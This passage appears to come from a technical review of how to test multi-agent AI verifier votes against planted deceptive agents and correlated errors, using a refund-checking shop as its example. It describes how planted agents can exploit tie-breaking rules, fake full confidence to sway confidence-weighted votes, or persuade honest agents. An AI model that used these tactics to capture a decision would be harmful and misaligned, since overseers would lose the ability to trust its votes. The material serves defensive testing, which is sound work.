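Xu, Ounis and colleagues instead measured how similar the agents' answers were. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings, and treated answers as equivalent if they gave the same verdict and the angle between their embeddings was small enough. They then planted agents that gave the same verdict as the honest ones but supported it with corrupted reasoning.

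The honest answers varied too much for this to work. The limit was an angle of 0.65 radians, but a tenth of the honest answers lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while the typical planted answer was between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away. A limit wide enough to admit the honest answers would also admit most of the planted ones. Simply comparing the words in the answers worked better than the embedding model but still missed many planted answers.

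Changing the format of the answers helped more than changing the filter. Requiring a stricter format shrank the spread among honest answers by a factor of 20, while the planted answers stayed as far away as before. The shop can do the same by giving each verifier's vote labelled fields, like those in the worker's evidence, so that ordinary code can compare the votes exactly.

### How two votes captured a tie

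Exact comparison doesn't make a vote safe if the rules for counting are wrong. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found such a mistake in their own protocol. Ten agents, two of them planted, judged whether the evidence supported a claim about the climate. Five honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three found that it supported the claim. The planted agents sided with the three, which tied the vote at five each. The protocol broke ties in favour of "support", so it issued a fully signed certificate for the honest minority's view.

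The protocol went wrong because its quorum was too small to guarantee enough overlap. It required 2*f* + 1 = 5 votes, which is safe for seven agents, but a team of ten can contain two separate groups of five. Two quorums of size *q* are guaranteed to share more than *f* members only if 2*q* − *n* exceeds *f*, so a team of ten with two traitors needs a quorum of at least seven.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues repaired the protocol by requiring a lead of at least one vote, and it still reached almost as many decisions. This prevents ties, but planted agents can still change the result of a close vote. If the honest agents split four, three and one, two planted agents can join the three and win by five to four. The researchers prove that the result is guaranteed to match the most common honest verdict only if the lead is greater than *f*. A tester should therefore have the planted agents read the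 counting rules and vote last, and should include requests on which the honest agents disagree.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Some designs count votes unequally. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

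The experiment doesn't support their claim that language agents are more reliable than traditional ones and can tolerate six malicious members out of seven, far beyond the classical limit. The "malicious" agents ran a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and were trying to answer correctly. In the arithmetic test, between 63% and 71% of all first answers were right, so even if the one honest agent never made a mistake, the six malicious ones must have been right at least 57% of the time. By contrast, the researchers supplied the traditional agents' answers. Each test also had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

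On ten safety questions where most first answers were wrong, the language agents' group decision was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the topology. The classical limit covers agents that may do anything, so tolerating six weak agents doesn't contradict it.

A deceiver can exploit the weighting by claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three planted agents that always reported a confidence of 1.0. The honest agents had all answered a set of competition mathematics problems correctly before they talked to each other. After confidence weighting, their majority answer was right on only 10% of those problems.

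Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity instead of from what agents report, using a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers. With this version, the group decision was right on all ten questions in both tests and every topology. The method requires access to each model's internals, which companies that rent out models seldom give, and someone other than the deceiver has to run the classifier.

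### Combining the scores of several judges

DecentLLMs selects an answer by score instead of checking whether agents' answers are equal. Worker agents write answers independently, and evaluator agents score each one from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. Each evaluator's scores for an answer form a point in five dimensions. The system combines these points using their geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

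A geometric median, unlike an average, barely moves when one point is far from the rest. In an example from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, eight honest evaluators gave a correct answer total scores between 66 and 100, and a planted evaluator gave it zero. The zero would have lowered the average from 88.8 to 78.9, but the geometric median was 88.2.

In the same example, the researchers added planted evaluators one at a time. The system chose a correct answer with up to six of them, but with seven it chose the planted worker's answer, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The planted scores probably won because they were identical and so formed the tightest cluster, while the honest scores differed. The test used a single question, and the planted worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers that were easy to spot.

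The evidence for an advantage over voting is also weak. DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 questions right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote, but the researchers didn't run those votes. They assumed that a majority vote would settle on the answer ranked in the middle.

A deceiver can succeed without corrupting any evaluators if it writes a wrong answer that honest evaluators rate highly. In the example, an incorrect answer scored 83.0 and a correct one 55.6. The geometric median protects against dishonest scores but can't correct an honest mistake that most evaluators make.

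### Letting each agent judge its colleagues

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score its own answer and the answers it receives in the same way, ignoring what the senders claim about themselves. The agent then drops up to *f* of the answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and rewrites its answer using the rest. This works like the trimming filter, except that it ranks answers by the agent's scores instead of by numerical value and cuts only from the bottom.

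Against the three planted agents that claimed to be certain, this kept the honest majority right on 93.3% of the mathematics problems, far better than 10%. But all four honest agents were right at the start, so a majority vote on the seven first answers would have been right every time, and discussion could only make the result worse. The discussion also took 91 model calls per problem, for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven for a vote.

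Discussion can help weaker models. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, small models improved from about 42% to 44% accuracy to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger agents improved slightly too. A tester should therefore compare any design that uses discussion with a plain count of the agents' first answers. Few of these studies report that count.

The method depends on how well each agent can judge the others' answers. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers from other agents low scores and discard them. Their test was also easy, because the planted agents replayed a weak model's answers and lied only about their confidence, which the method does not use. Trimming, confidence weighting and receiver-side scoring cannot remove a false argument that the receiving agents believe. When Ju and colleagues tested them against an insider trained to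 persuade, accuracy fell to between 32% and 46%, compared with about 68% without the insider.

### Measuring indecision and wrong decisions separately

A stricter voting rule turns some wrong decisions into no decision, so a tester has to count wrong decisions and non-decisions separately. The results below assume that each honest verifier is right 90% of the time, a planted verifier always votes for the wrong outcome, and a trusted program counts the votes. They also assume that the honest verifiers err independently, which may not be true of a real team.

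| Verifiers | Matching votes required | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest | 2 | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Two honest, one planted | 2 | 81.0% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Four honest | 3 | 94.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Three honest, one planted | 3 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |

Having 2*f* + 1 agents does not guarantee a correct decision here, because two honest verifiers outvote one planted verifier only when both are right. The shop therefore makes a wrong decision in 19% of cases. Adding a fourth verifier and requiring a quorum of three reduces this to 2.8%, but lets the planted agent block nearly a quarter of the decisions.

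The shop can pass undecided requests to a member of staff, which takes time but avoids paying a refund by mistake. About one request in 20 will go to staff even when every verifier is honest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often a verifier is hostile and whether a wrong refund costs the shop more than a few minutes of staff time.

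## Measuring how often agents fail together

The error rates calculated for the shop's verifiers depend on honest verifiers making mistakes independently, and so does the fourth assumption. Schneider's machines were physically separate, which was a reason to expect independent failures. That reason doesn't apply to three verifiers running the same model, and even different models may have learned from much the same text. A tester can measure how far a team is from independence by recording which requests each verifier gets wrong and counting how often the errors coincide.

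### One common cause among five voters

Suppose five verifiers each give the wrong answer on 10% of requests, and the shop follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

The three terms cover three, four and five verifiers erring at once.

Now suppose that 30% of each verifier's errors come from a single cause that affects all five together. All five are then wrong on 3% of requests. On the other 97%, each errs separately about 7.2% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%, and the majority is wrong on 0.34% of them. The overall error is

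0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0034 ≈ 3.3%,

nearly four times the independent figure. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of each part's failures that come from the common cause.

Adding verifiers helps the majority correct only the errors they make separately, so it can't reduce the majority's error below 3%. Tripling the team from five to 15 lowers the error to 3.0%, while keeping five verifiers and halving beta, the fraction of errors they share, lowers it to 2.1%.

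### Why independence fails without contact

Agents can also fail together without any common fault, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, built a model of this for separately written programs. It rests on what Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, describe as the likelihood that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Call this θ(*x*) for input *x*. Two programs chosen separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

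P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independent failures would, even if they were developed separately.

Suppose that each verifier errs on 5% of ordinary requests but on 55% of the 10% that are difficult. Its overall error rate is still 10%. Two verifiers are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The table shows how often the majority is wrong in each of the three cases.

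| Verifiers | Independent errors | Common cause, beta 0.3 | A difficult tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

In the last column, the error falls and then rises again. On the difficult requests, each verifier is wrong more often than it is right, so a larger team is more likely to reach the wrong majority. With an unlimited number of verifiers, the error would return to 10%.

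Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose a second kind of verifier also errs on 55% of a difficult tenth of requests and 5% of the rest, but its difficult tenth doesn't overlap with the first kind's. One verifier of each kind will both be wrong on only 0.75% of requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This is the theoretical case for mixing models, but it holds only if different models have difficulty with different requests, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

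Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that once an ordinary program fails on an input, it will always fail on that input until someone removes the fault. A language agent's answers vary between runs, so even a single model has its own difficulty function, which gives its probability of failing on each input. A tester can estimate this function by repeating each request.

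### The Knight-Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities worked from one specification for a program that had to determine from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile.

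Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter the same fault out of every version. The versions then ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

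To get the prediction, let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which program *i* fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all programs of the chance that this one fails and the others don't. The chance that two or more fail is Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over *T* inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is *μ* = *T*Pₘ, with a standard deviation *σ* of √(*T*Pₘ(1 − Pₘ)). If the experiment finds *K* of them, the test statistic is

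*z* = (*K* − *μ*)/*σ*.

A *z* above 2.33 has about a 1% chance of arising under independence. Knight and Leveson got 100.5.

*z* measures how strong the evidence is, not how much the programs have in common. With a hundredth of the inputs and the same failure rates, *z* would be about a tenth as large, but the ratio of observed to expected failures would still be about ten.

About half of the faults in the students' programs involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. They also thought that none came from ambiguity in the specification,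 which they had revised after an earlier experiment. They warned that the result covers one small problem, and that N-version programming can still be useful even though it is less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and ran on a million inputs.

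Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.36, with a standard deviation of about 10.7, so *z* is 29.2. The ratio of observed to expected is 3.7, compared with ten for the students. One very bad program lowers this ratio because it failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected coincidences. Within each language, the programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with expected values of 24 for Python, 4.9 for Rust and 2.7 for Pascal.

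The number 419 recurs because many of the programs have the same fault. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs with identical sets of failures. Only 21 programs had any failures, so 16 of them must have failed on the same inputs (120 pairs) and two others must have matched each other (one pair). The 16 include programs in all three languages and from more than one coding tool.

The most common mistake involved two launch conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. In this case, though, the specification seems clear enough, and the agents seem to have taken the same wrong shortcut, much as the students did with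 their cosines.

### What the voting added

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the perfect record has a simpler explanation. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on their own, and a group with two flawless members can't be outvoted by the third. The number of such groups is

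(27 × 26/2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25)/6 = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296.

The remaining 1,548 groups have their record because their members' failures did not coincide. They make up 22% of the 7,000 groups with at most one flawless member.

The fall in the average has a similar explanation. The worst program contributes 218 of the 387 failures, and without it the average single program fails on 173 inputs. In a vote, the other two members can usually outvote a program like that. Voting does not correct the shared circle mistake when two members of the group have it, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs.

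Voting still helps a developer who can't tell in advance which programs are flawless, since all 48, including the worst, had passed the same kind of acceptance test. But all 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed were flawless, so a developer who had known to choose Codex would have gained more from that than from voting.

### Shared wrong answers across models

Agents that answer questions also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

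| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Agreement by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy will agree about 13.5 points more than two models of average accuracy. Replacing weak verifiers with strong ones should therefore reduce errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to outvote.

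Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Some of the agreement above that baseline comes from well-written questions and would appear among human test-takers too. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer are recorded as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors.

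*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend when 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests. The weaker models in the second study often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them. Measuring the models in the actual team is more reliable than assuming either trend holds.

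### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

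The vote beat the 15 models' average score of 74.6% by almost ten points, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. The vote lost to the best model partly because it gave that model the same weight as one that scored 57.7%. Using the best model alone is better if it is known which one that is, but otherwise the vote would do better than a model picked at random.

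They also report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but can't extract it. The figure is almost meaningless, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

### Errors that repeat and errors that average out

Averaging many answers from the same model removes most of the random error but not the bias the answers share. Suppose a city has 1,000 buses, and a model asked to estimate the number gives answers between 80 and 120. The average of thirty answers will be very close to 100, a tenth of the true number.

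Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two kinds separately. Their questions were Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

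error = *μ* + *cⱼ* + *u*.

Here *μ* is the model's overall bias, *cⱼ* is the additional error that all its answers to question *j* share, and *u* is the random variation of a single answer. The share of the total variance that comes from *cⱼ* is *ρ*, which had a median of 0.906 across models.

The answers from a team of *N* agents are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent answers. The same correction applies to repeated runs of one request. With *ρ* at 0.906, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. In practice, teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single agent. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question.

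On any one question, the agents' random variations were uncorrelated, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The teams gained so little because each question biased all the answers in the same direction. Different models also shared much of this bias, but less than copies of the same model did. With a correlation of 0.591 between answers from two different models, thirty such answers are worth 1.65 independent ones, according to Fortuna and Bertalanič.

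Changing how much the agents disagreed had little effect on their error. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers within a team but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the spread but didn't change the shared error, so agreement after a discussion is poor evidence that an answer is right.

These were fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, and models probably share more errors on Fermi problems than when looking up a refund rule. The shop can get its own figure by running each verifier about ten times on each of a few hundred past requests with known answers. If a verifier fails on the same requests every time, adding more copies of it won't help.

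### Comparing the measures

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. This measure doesn't work for the refund pipeline, because wrong votes on a refund always match. It is useful when there are many possible answers, since wrong answers that differ are less likely to form a majority, but it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore multiply the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is by the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong.

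Excess co-failure compares the number of shared failures with the number expected if agents failed independently. It suits yes-or-no decisions and needs only a record of which agents were wrong on each request. For two programs that fail *Fᵢ* and *Fⱼ* of *T* tests, Nogueira and colleagues expect *FᵢFⱼ*/*T* shared failures and divide the excess by its standard deviation, as Knight and Leveson did. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. It is hard to tell from these scores how large the excess is, because each problem had only ten ordinary tests. If two programs each fail one test in ten, there is a one in ten chance that they fail the same test by coincidence, which gives a score of 3.0.

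Redundancy effectiveness is the actual gain from voting divided by the gain voting would give if failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues found values of 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the programs came from one model, the values fell to 0.27 and 0.24.

The measures can rank two teams differently. The table applies them to the invented teams of five verifiers, using the error rate per request.

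| | Independent errors | Common cause | A difficult tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two given verifiers both wrong | 1% | 3.5% | 3.25% |
| Majority of five wrong | 0.86% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Redundancy effectiveness | 1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The team with the common cause looks slightly worse when judged by pairs, but its majority is wrong only about half as often as the majority in the team with difficult requests. Comparing pairs helps a tester find which verifiers resemble each other, but to learn how well the team will do, the tester has to replay the recorded answers through the actual voting rule.

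A thousand requests are enough to test independence in teams with error rates like these. Independence predicts that two given verifiers will both be wrong on about ten of them, and in the invented teams they would both be wrong on more than thirty. But if two very reliable verifiers each err once in 100,000 requests, independence predicts one joint error in ten billion, which no test can check. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

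### Whether diversity predicts joint failure

It is hard to choose a diverse team without first collecting its errors. The leaderboards show that using models with different names is not enough, and varying the prompts adds little. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests of groups of three, mixing models raised redundancy effectiveness from 0.27 to 0.44, mixing programming languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompting styles raised it from 0.41 to 0.44.

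Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with an ordinary compression program. Two responses have patterns in common if they take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They estimated how much of this similarity comes from the length of the texts and the characters they contain by shuffling each text and compressing it again, then removed that part.

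Pairs of models that differed more by this compression measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation between difference and shared errors averaged −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. With two better measures of meaning, it shrank to between −0.106 and −0.128. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

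The practical gain was modest. Teams of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for teams of similar accuracy. The method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to narrow a list of candidate models before paying for a proper test.

A developer with labelled data can choose models more directly. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. Their method for correlated errors repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most information about the right answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. This method beat picking by accuracy on two question sets and one set of film reviews.

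They also prove that correlation puts a lower limit on the error rate. In their model, hidden variables with a correlation of *ρ* determine which agents err. If each agent is wrong with probability *ε*, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of them is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*ε*)/√*ρ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that err 10% of the time and a *ρ* of 0.5, the limit is about 3.5%.

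### When voting still helps

Voting helps most when each agent is usually right on the given request and its errors are mostly random. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw one large gain, when the model gpt-oss-20b estimated how many objects were in a container. Using a team of thirty reduced the model's error by 21.7%. That set had only 15 questions, but random variation made up a larger share of the error than in their other sets, and averaging should help in that case.

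Mixing different models also helps when the members are about equally good and nobody knows which is best. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination that beat their best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems for which its program had passed a basic check. A tester should therefore always report the best member's score beside the team's.

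How much a stricter quorum helps depends on why the verifiers fail together. If the shop acts only when all five verifiers agree, wrong decisions fall from 6.0% to 0.5% in the team with a difficult tenth, because the verifiers rarely all make the same mistake. In the team with a common cause, they fall only from 3.3% to 3.0%, because that cause makes all five err at once. Both teams pass about 30% of requests to staff, so the second shop takes on that extra work for very little reduction in errors.

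The tester can distinguish these cases by counting how many verifiers were wrong on each request that the majority got wrong. If the count is often three or four, a stricter quorum will catch many of the errors. If it is nearly always five, the shop has to find out what the verifiers share, which may be the model, a piece of evidence, or a tool.

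## Finding the causes that several agents share

When all five verifiers make the same mistake on the same refund request, something they share probably caused it. Such a cause would violate the fourth assumption, which is that no single cause makes more than *f* agents fail, where *f* is the number of failures the system is designed to tolerate. A tester can check the assumption by listing what the agents share, working out how many votes each shared part could change, and then breaking those parts.

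### Racks, power cables and shared evidence

Data centre engineers have long dealt with this problem. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) defines a failure domain as a set of machines expected to fail together, for example because they share a network switch or a power cable. In a year of records from Google's storage clusters, 37% of machine failures came in bursts, with each failure less than two minutes after the one before. Only 3% of the bursts that hit ten or more machines had every machine on a different rack. Three copies of a file are therefore much safer on three racks than on one.

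Other dependencies are harder to see than a rack. In *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing backup systems for hidden shared parts before anything fails. Wright's 2015 lecture slides on their work give an example from Amazon's cloud, where a glitch on one storage server disabled the storage service across a region, and virtual machines that relied on it failed too.

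Agents that vote can share even more. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, list models, training data, prompts, retrieval sources, tools, evidence and the companies that provide the models. In the shop, faults in shared parts could look like this:

| Shared cause | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Base model | Every verifier reads 03/04 as 3 April when the courier means 4 March |
| Prompt template | The template gives the refund period as 60 days |
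| Retrieval index | A search of the policy pages returns last year's refund rule |
| Telemetry | The feed of delivery scans stops updating, so the coat seems never to have arrived |
| Tool backend | The order database returns the customer's previous order |
| Planner's premise | The planner tells every verifier that the coat was a Christmas present with a longer refund period |

Unlike a machine, which sits in one rack, a verifier belongs to several of these groups at once, and its groups change with what it looks up for each request. A false date also affects only the verifiers that accept it as true, whereas a power cut stops every machine on the rack.

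The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which covers teams of models that settle bets on real events, distinguishes errors caused by missing evidence from errors in which all the models misread evidence they had. A second source can supply a missing fact, but it won't help if every verifier misreads the date format.

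### Honest voters who are wrong

A verifier that relies on a false date still follows the voting rules. It replies on time, signs its vote and sends every other agent the same vote, so an agreement protocol treats it as correct and doesn't count it among the *f* faulty agents. He and Yu therefore add a second number, *e*, for the maximum number of honest agents that will approve the same wrong action, except with some small stated probability. A wrong action can then collect up to *f* + *e* votes, so the quorum has to be larger than that.

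Suppose the shop has seven verifiers. One is planted, and three honest ones search the same outdated policy index. These four can all vote for a wrong refund, which gives it a majority, so the quorum has to be at least five. With a quorum of five, if the planted verifier withholds its vote on a valid refund, at least five of the six honest verifiers must approve it for the shop to reach a decision.

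The shop could instead count misled verifiers as Byzantine and keep the classical formula. He and Yu regard this as safe but crude. It also fails when every verifier reads the same index, because *f* then equals the number of verifiers, *n*, and the formula requires *n* to be at least 3*f* + 1.

### The structural cut

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures how many separate faults it takes for a vote to authorise a bad action. It calls a fault that starts a chain of causes a root. Its measure, the structural cut, is the smallest number of roots that together reach enough voters to authorise the action.

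Suppose five verifiers each check when the coat arrived. Verifiers 1 and 2 use the order database, 3 and 4 use the courier's tracking page, and 5 uses the driver's photograph of the parcel on the doorstep. The shop pays if three verifiers approve. One false source affects at most two verifiers, but any two false sources affect at least three, so the cut is 2.

If the order database supplied three of the verifiers, one fault could lead them to authorise the refund, and the cut would be 1. If the shop kept the original sources but required all five votes, all three sources would have to be false, and the cut would be 3.

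In general, let *h*(*s*) be the largest number of voters that any *s* roots can reach together. The cut is the smallest *s* for which *h*(*s*) is at least the number of votes required. With the original sources, *h*(1) = 2, *h*(2) = 4 and *h*(3) = 5.

| Votes required | Structural cut |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |

Requiring four votes instead of three leaves the cut at 2 but still makes the shop safer. With three votes required, any two false sources are enough, and a false database is also enough when combined with an ordinary mistake by one verifier that doesn't use it. This second kind of pair exists because He and Yu also give each voter its own root for mistakes that no other voter shares. With four required, the only pair that is enough is the database and the tracking page.

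The cut is a count of roots that doesn't account for how likely each one is to fail. In Google's records, a single machine failed about every four months on average and a whole rack about every ten years. A cut of 1 that depends on a very reliable source may be less dangerous than a cut of 2 that depends on sources that are often wrong.

### Why adding voters at a fixed threshold cannot raise the cut

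Suppose the shop adds three verifiers but still pays when any three approve. Any two false sources that produced three approvals before will still do so, and refusals from the new verifiers don't cancel those approvals. The cut therefore stays at 2 or falls. It falls to 1 if one of the new verifiers uses the order database, because that source then reaches three verifiers.

Raising the threshold along with the number of voters can help, depending on where the new voters get their evidence. With eight verifiers, a majority is five. If each new verifier has its own source, two false sources reach at most four verifiers, so the cut rises to 3. If all three new verifiers use the order database, that database alone reaches five verifiers, so the cut is 1.

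### How good the evidence is

He and Yu support the structural cut with proofs and simulations. They prove that a wrong decision takes at least as many faults as the cut, provided that the list of roots includes every fault that could lead a voter to approve wrongly and every voter each fault could reach. In one of their examples, two reviewers query separate interfaces and both have to approve, which gives a cut of 2. If both interfaces read the same database, the true cut is 1. Adding a shared cause to the list can lower the cut but never raise it, so an incomplete list can make a team look safer than it is.

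In the simulations, three reviewers decided by majority vote, and one source was false. They authorised the unsafe action in 97.3% of cases when they all used that source, and in 6.7% when each used a separate source. Giving the reviewers different model names made little difference, because the simulation decided at random, with preset probabilities, whether a reviewer believed a false source. The result is therefore a check on the arithmetic and can't show whether a second real model would have noticed the error.

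The list of roots for this comparison also left out the model. A team with one model and three sources had a cut of 2, but adding the shared model to the list would reduce the cut to 1. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. In the study, agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights, and each action needed approval from two small models. The table shows how often both approved an unsafe action.

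| | Both read the shared source | One reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A single check on the shared source approved 75.0% of unsafe actions, and asking the same model again achieved almost nothing. Changing the source helped far more than changing the model. However, the test favoured changing the source, because the injected faults affected only the data and the state of the system, not the models. A test that injected errors into one of the models could reverse the ranking.

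The independent source must also be unaffected by the particular fault. Using two models and an independent source cut wrong approvals to 7.3% when only the shared source was out of date, but the same arrangement still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions when every source was out of date.

The benefit disappeared in a separate check on questions about financial tables, because the verifiers weren't good enough at the task. One rejected every answer, and the other approved 20% of wrong answers when it read the correct table and 17% when it read a corrupted one.

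### Recording where the evidence came from

To calculate the cut, a tester needs to know which source each verifier used, but the verifiers' reports are a poor guide to this. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a small model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short memos, and tested whether a program could detect which estimates came from the same memo. Each company had four estimates, based either on one memo or on four. The program grouped the estimates' explanations by similarity and counted each group as one source. Changing the wording of the explanations changed its count by 1.4 on average, while going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.04. The test is artificial because the explanations came from templates instead of the model, but it shows that reports based on the same source can look independent.

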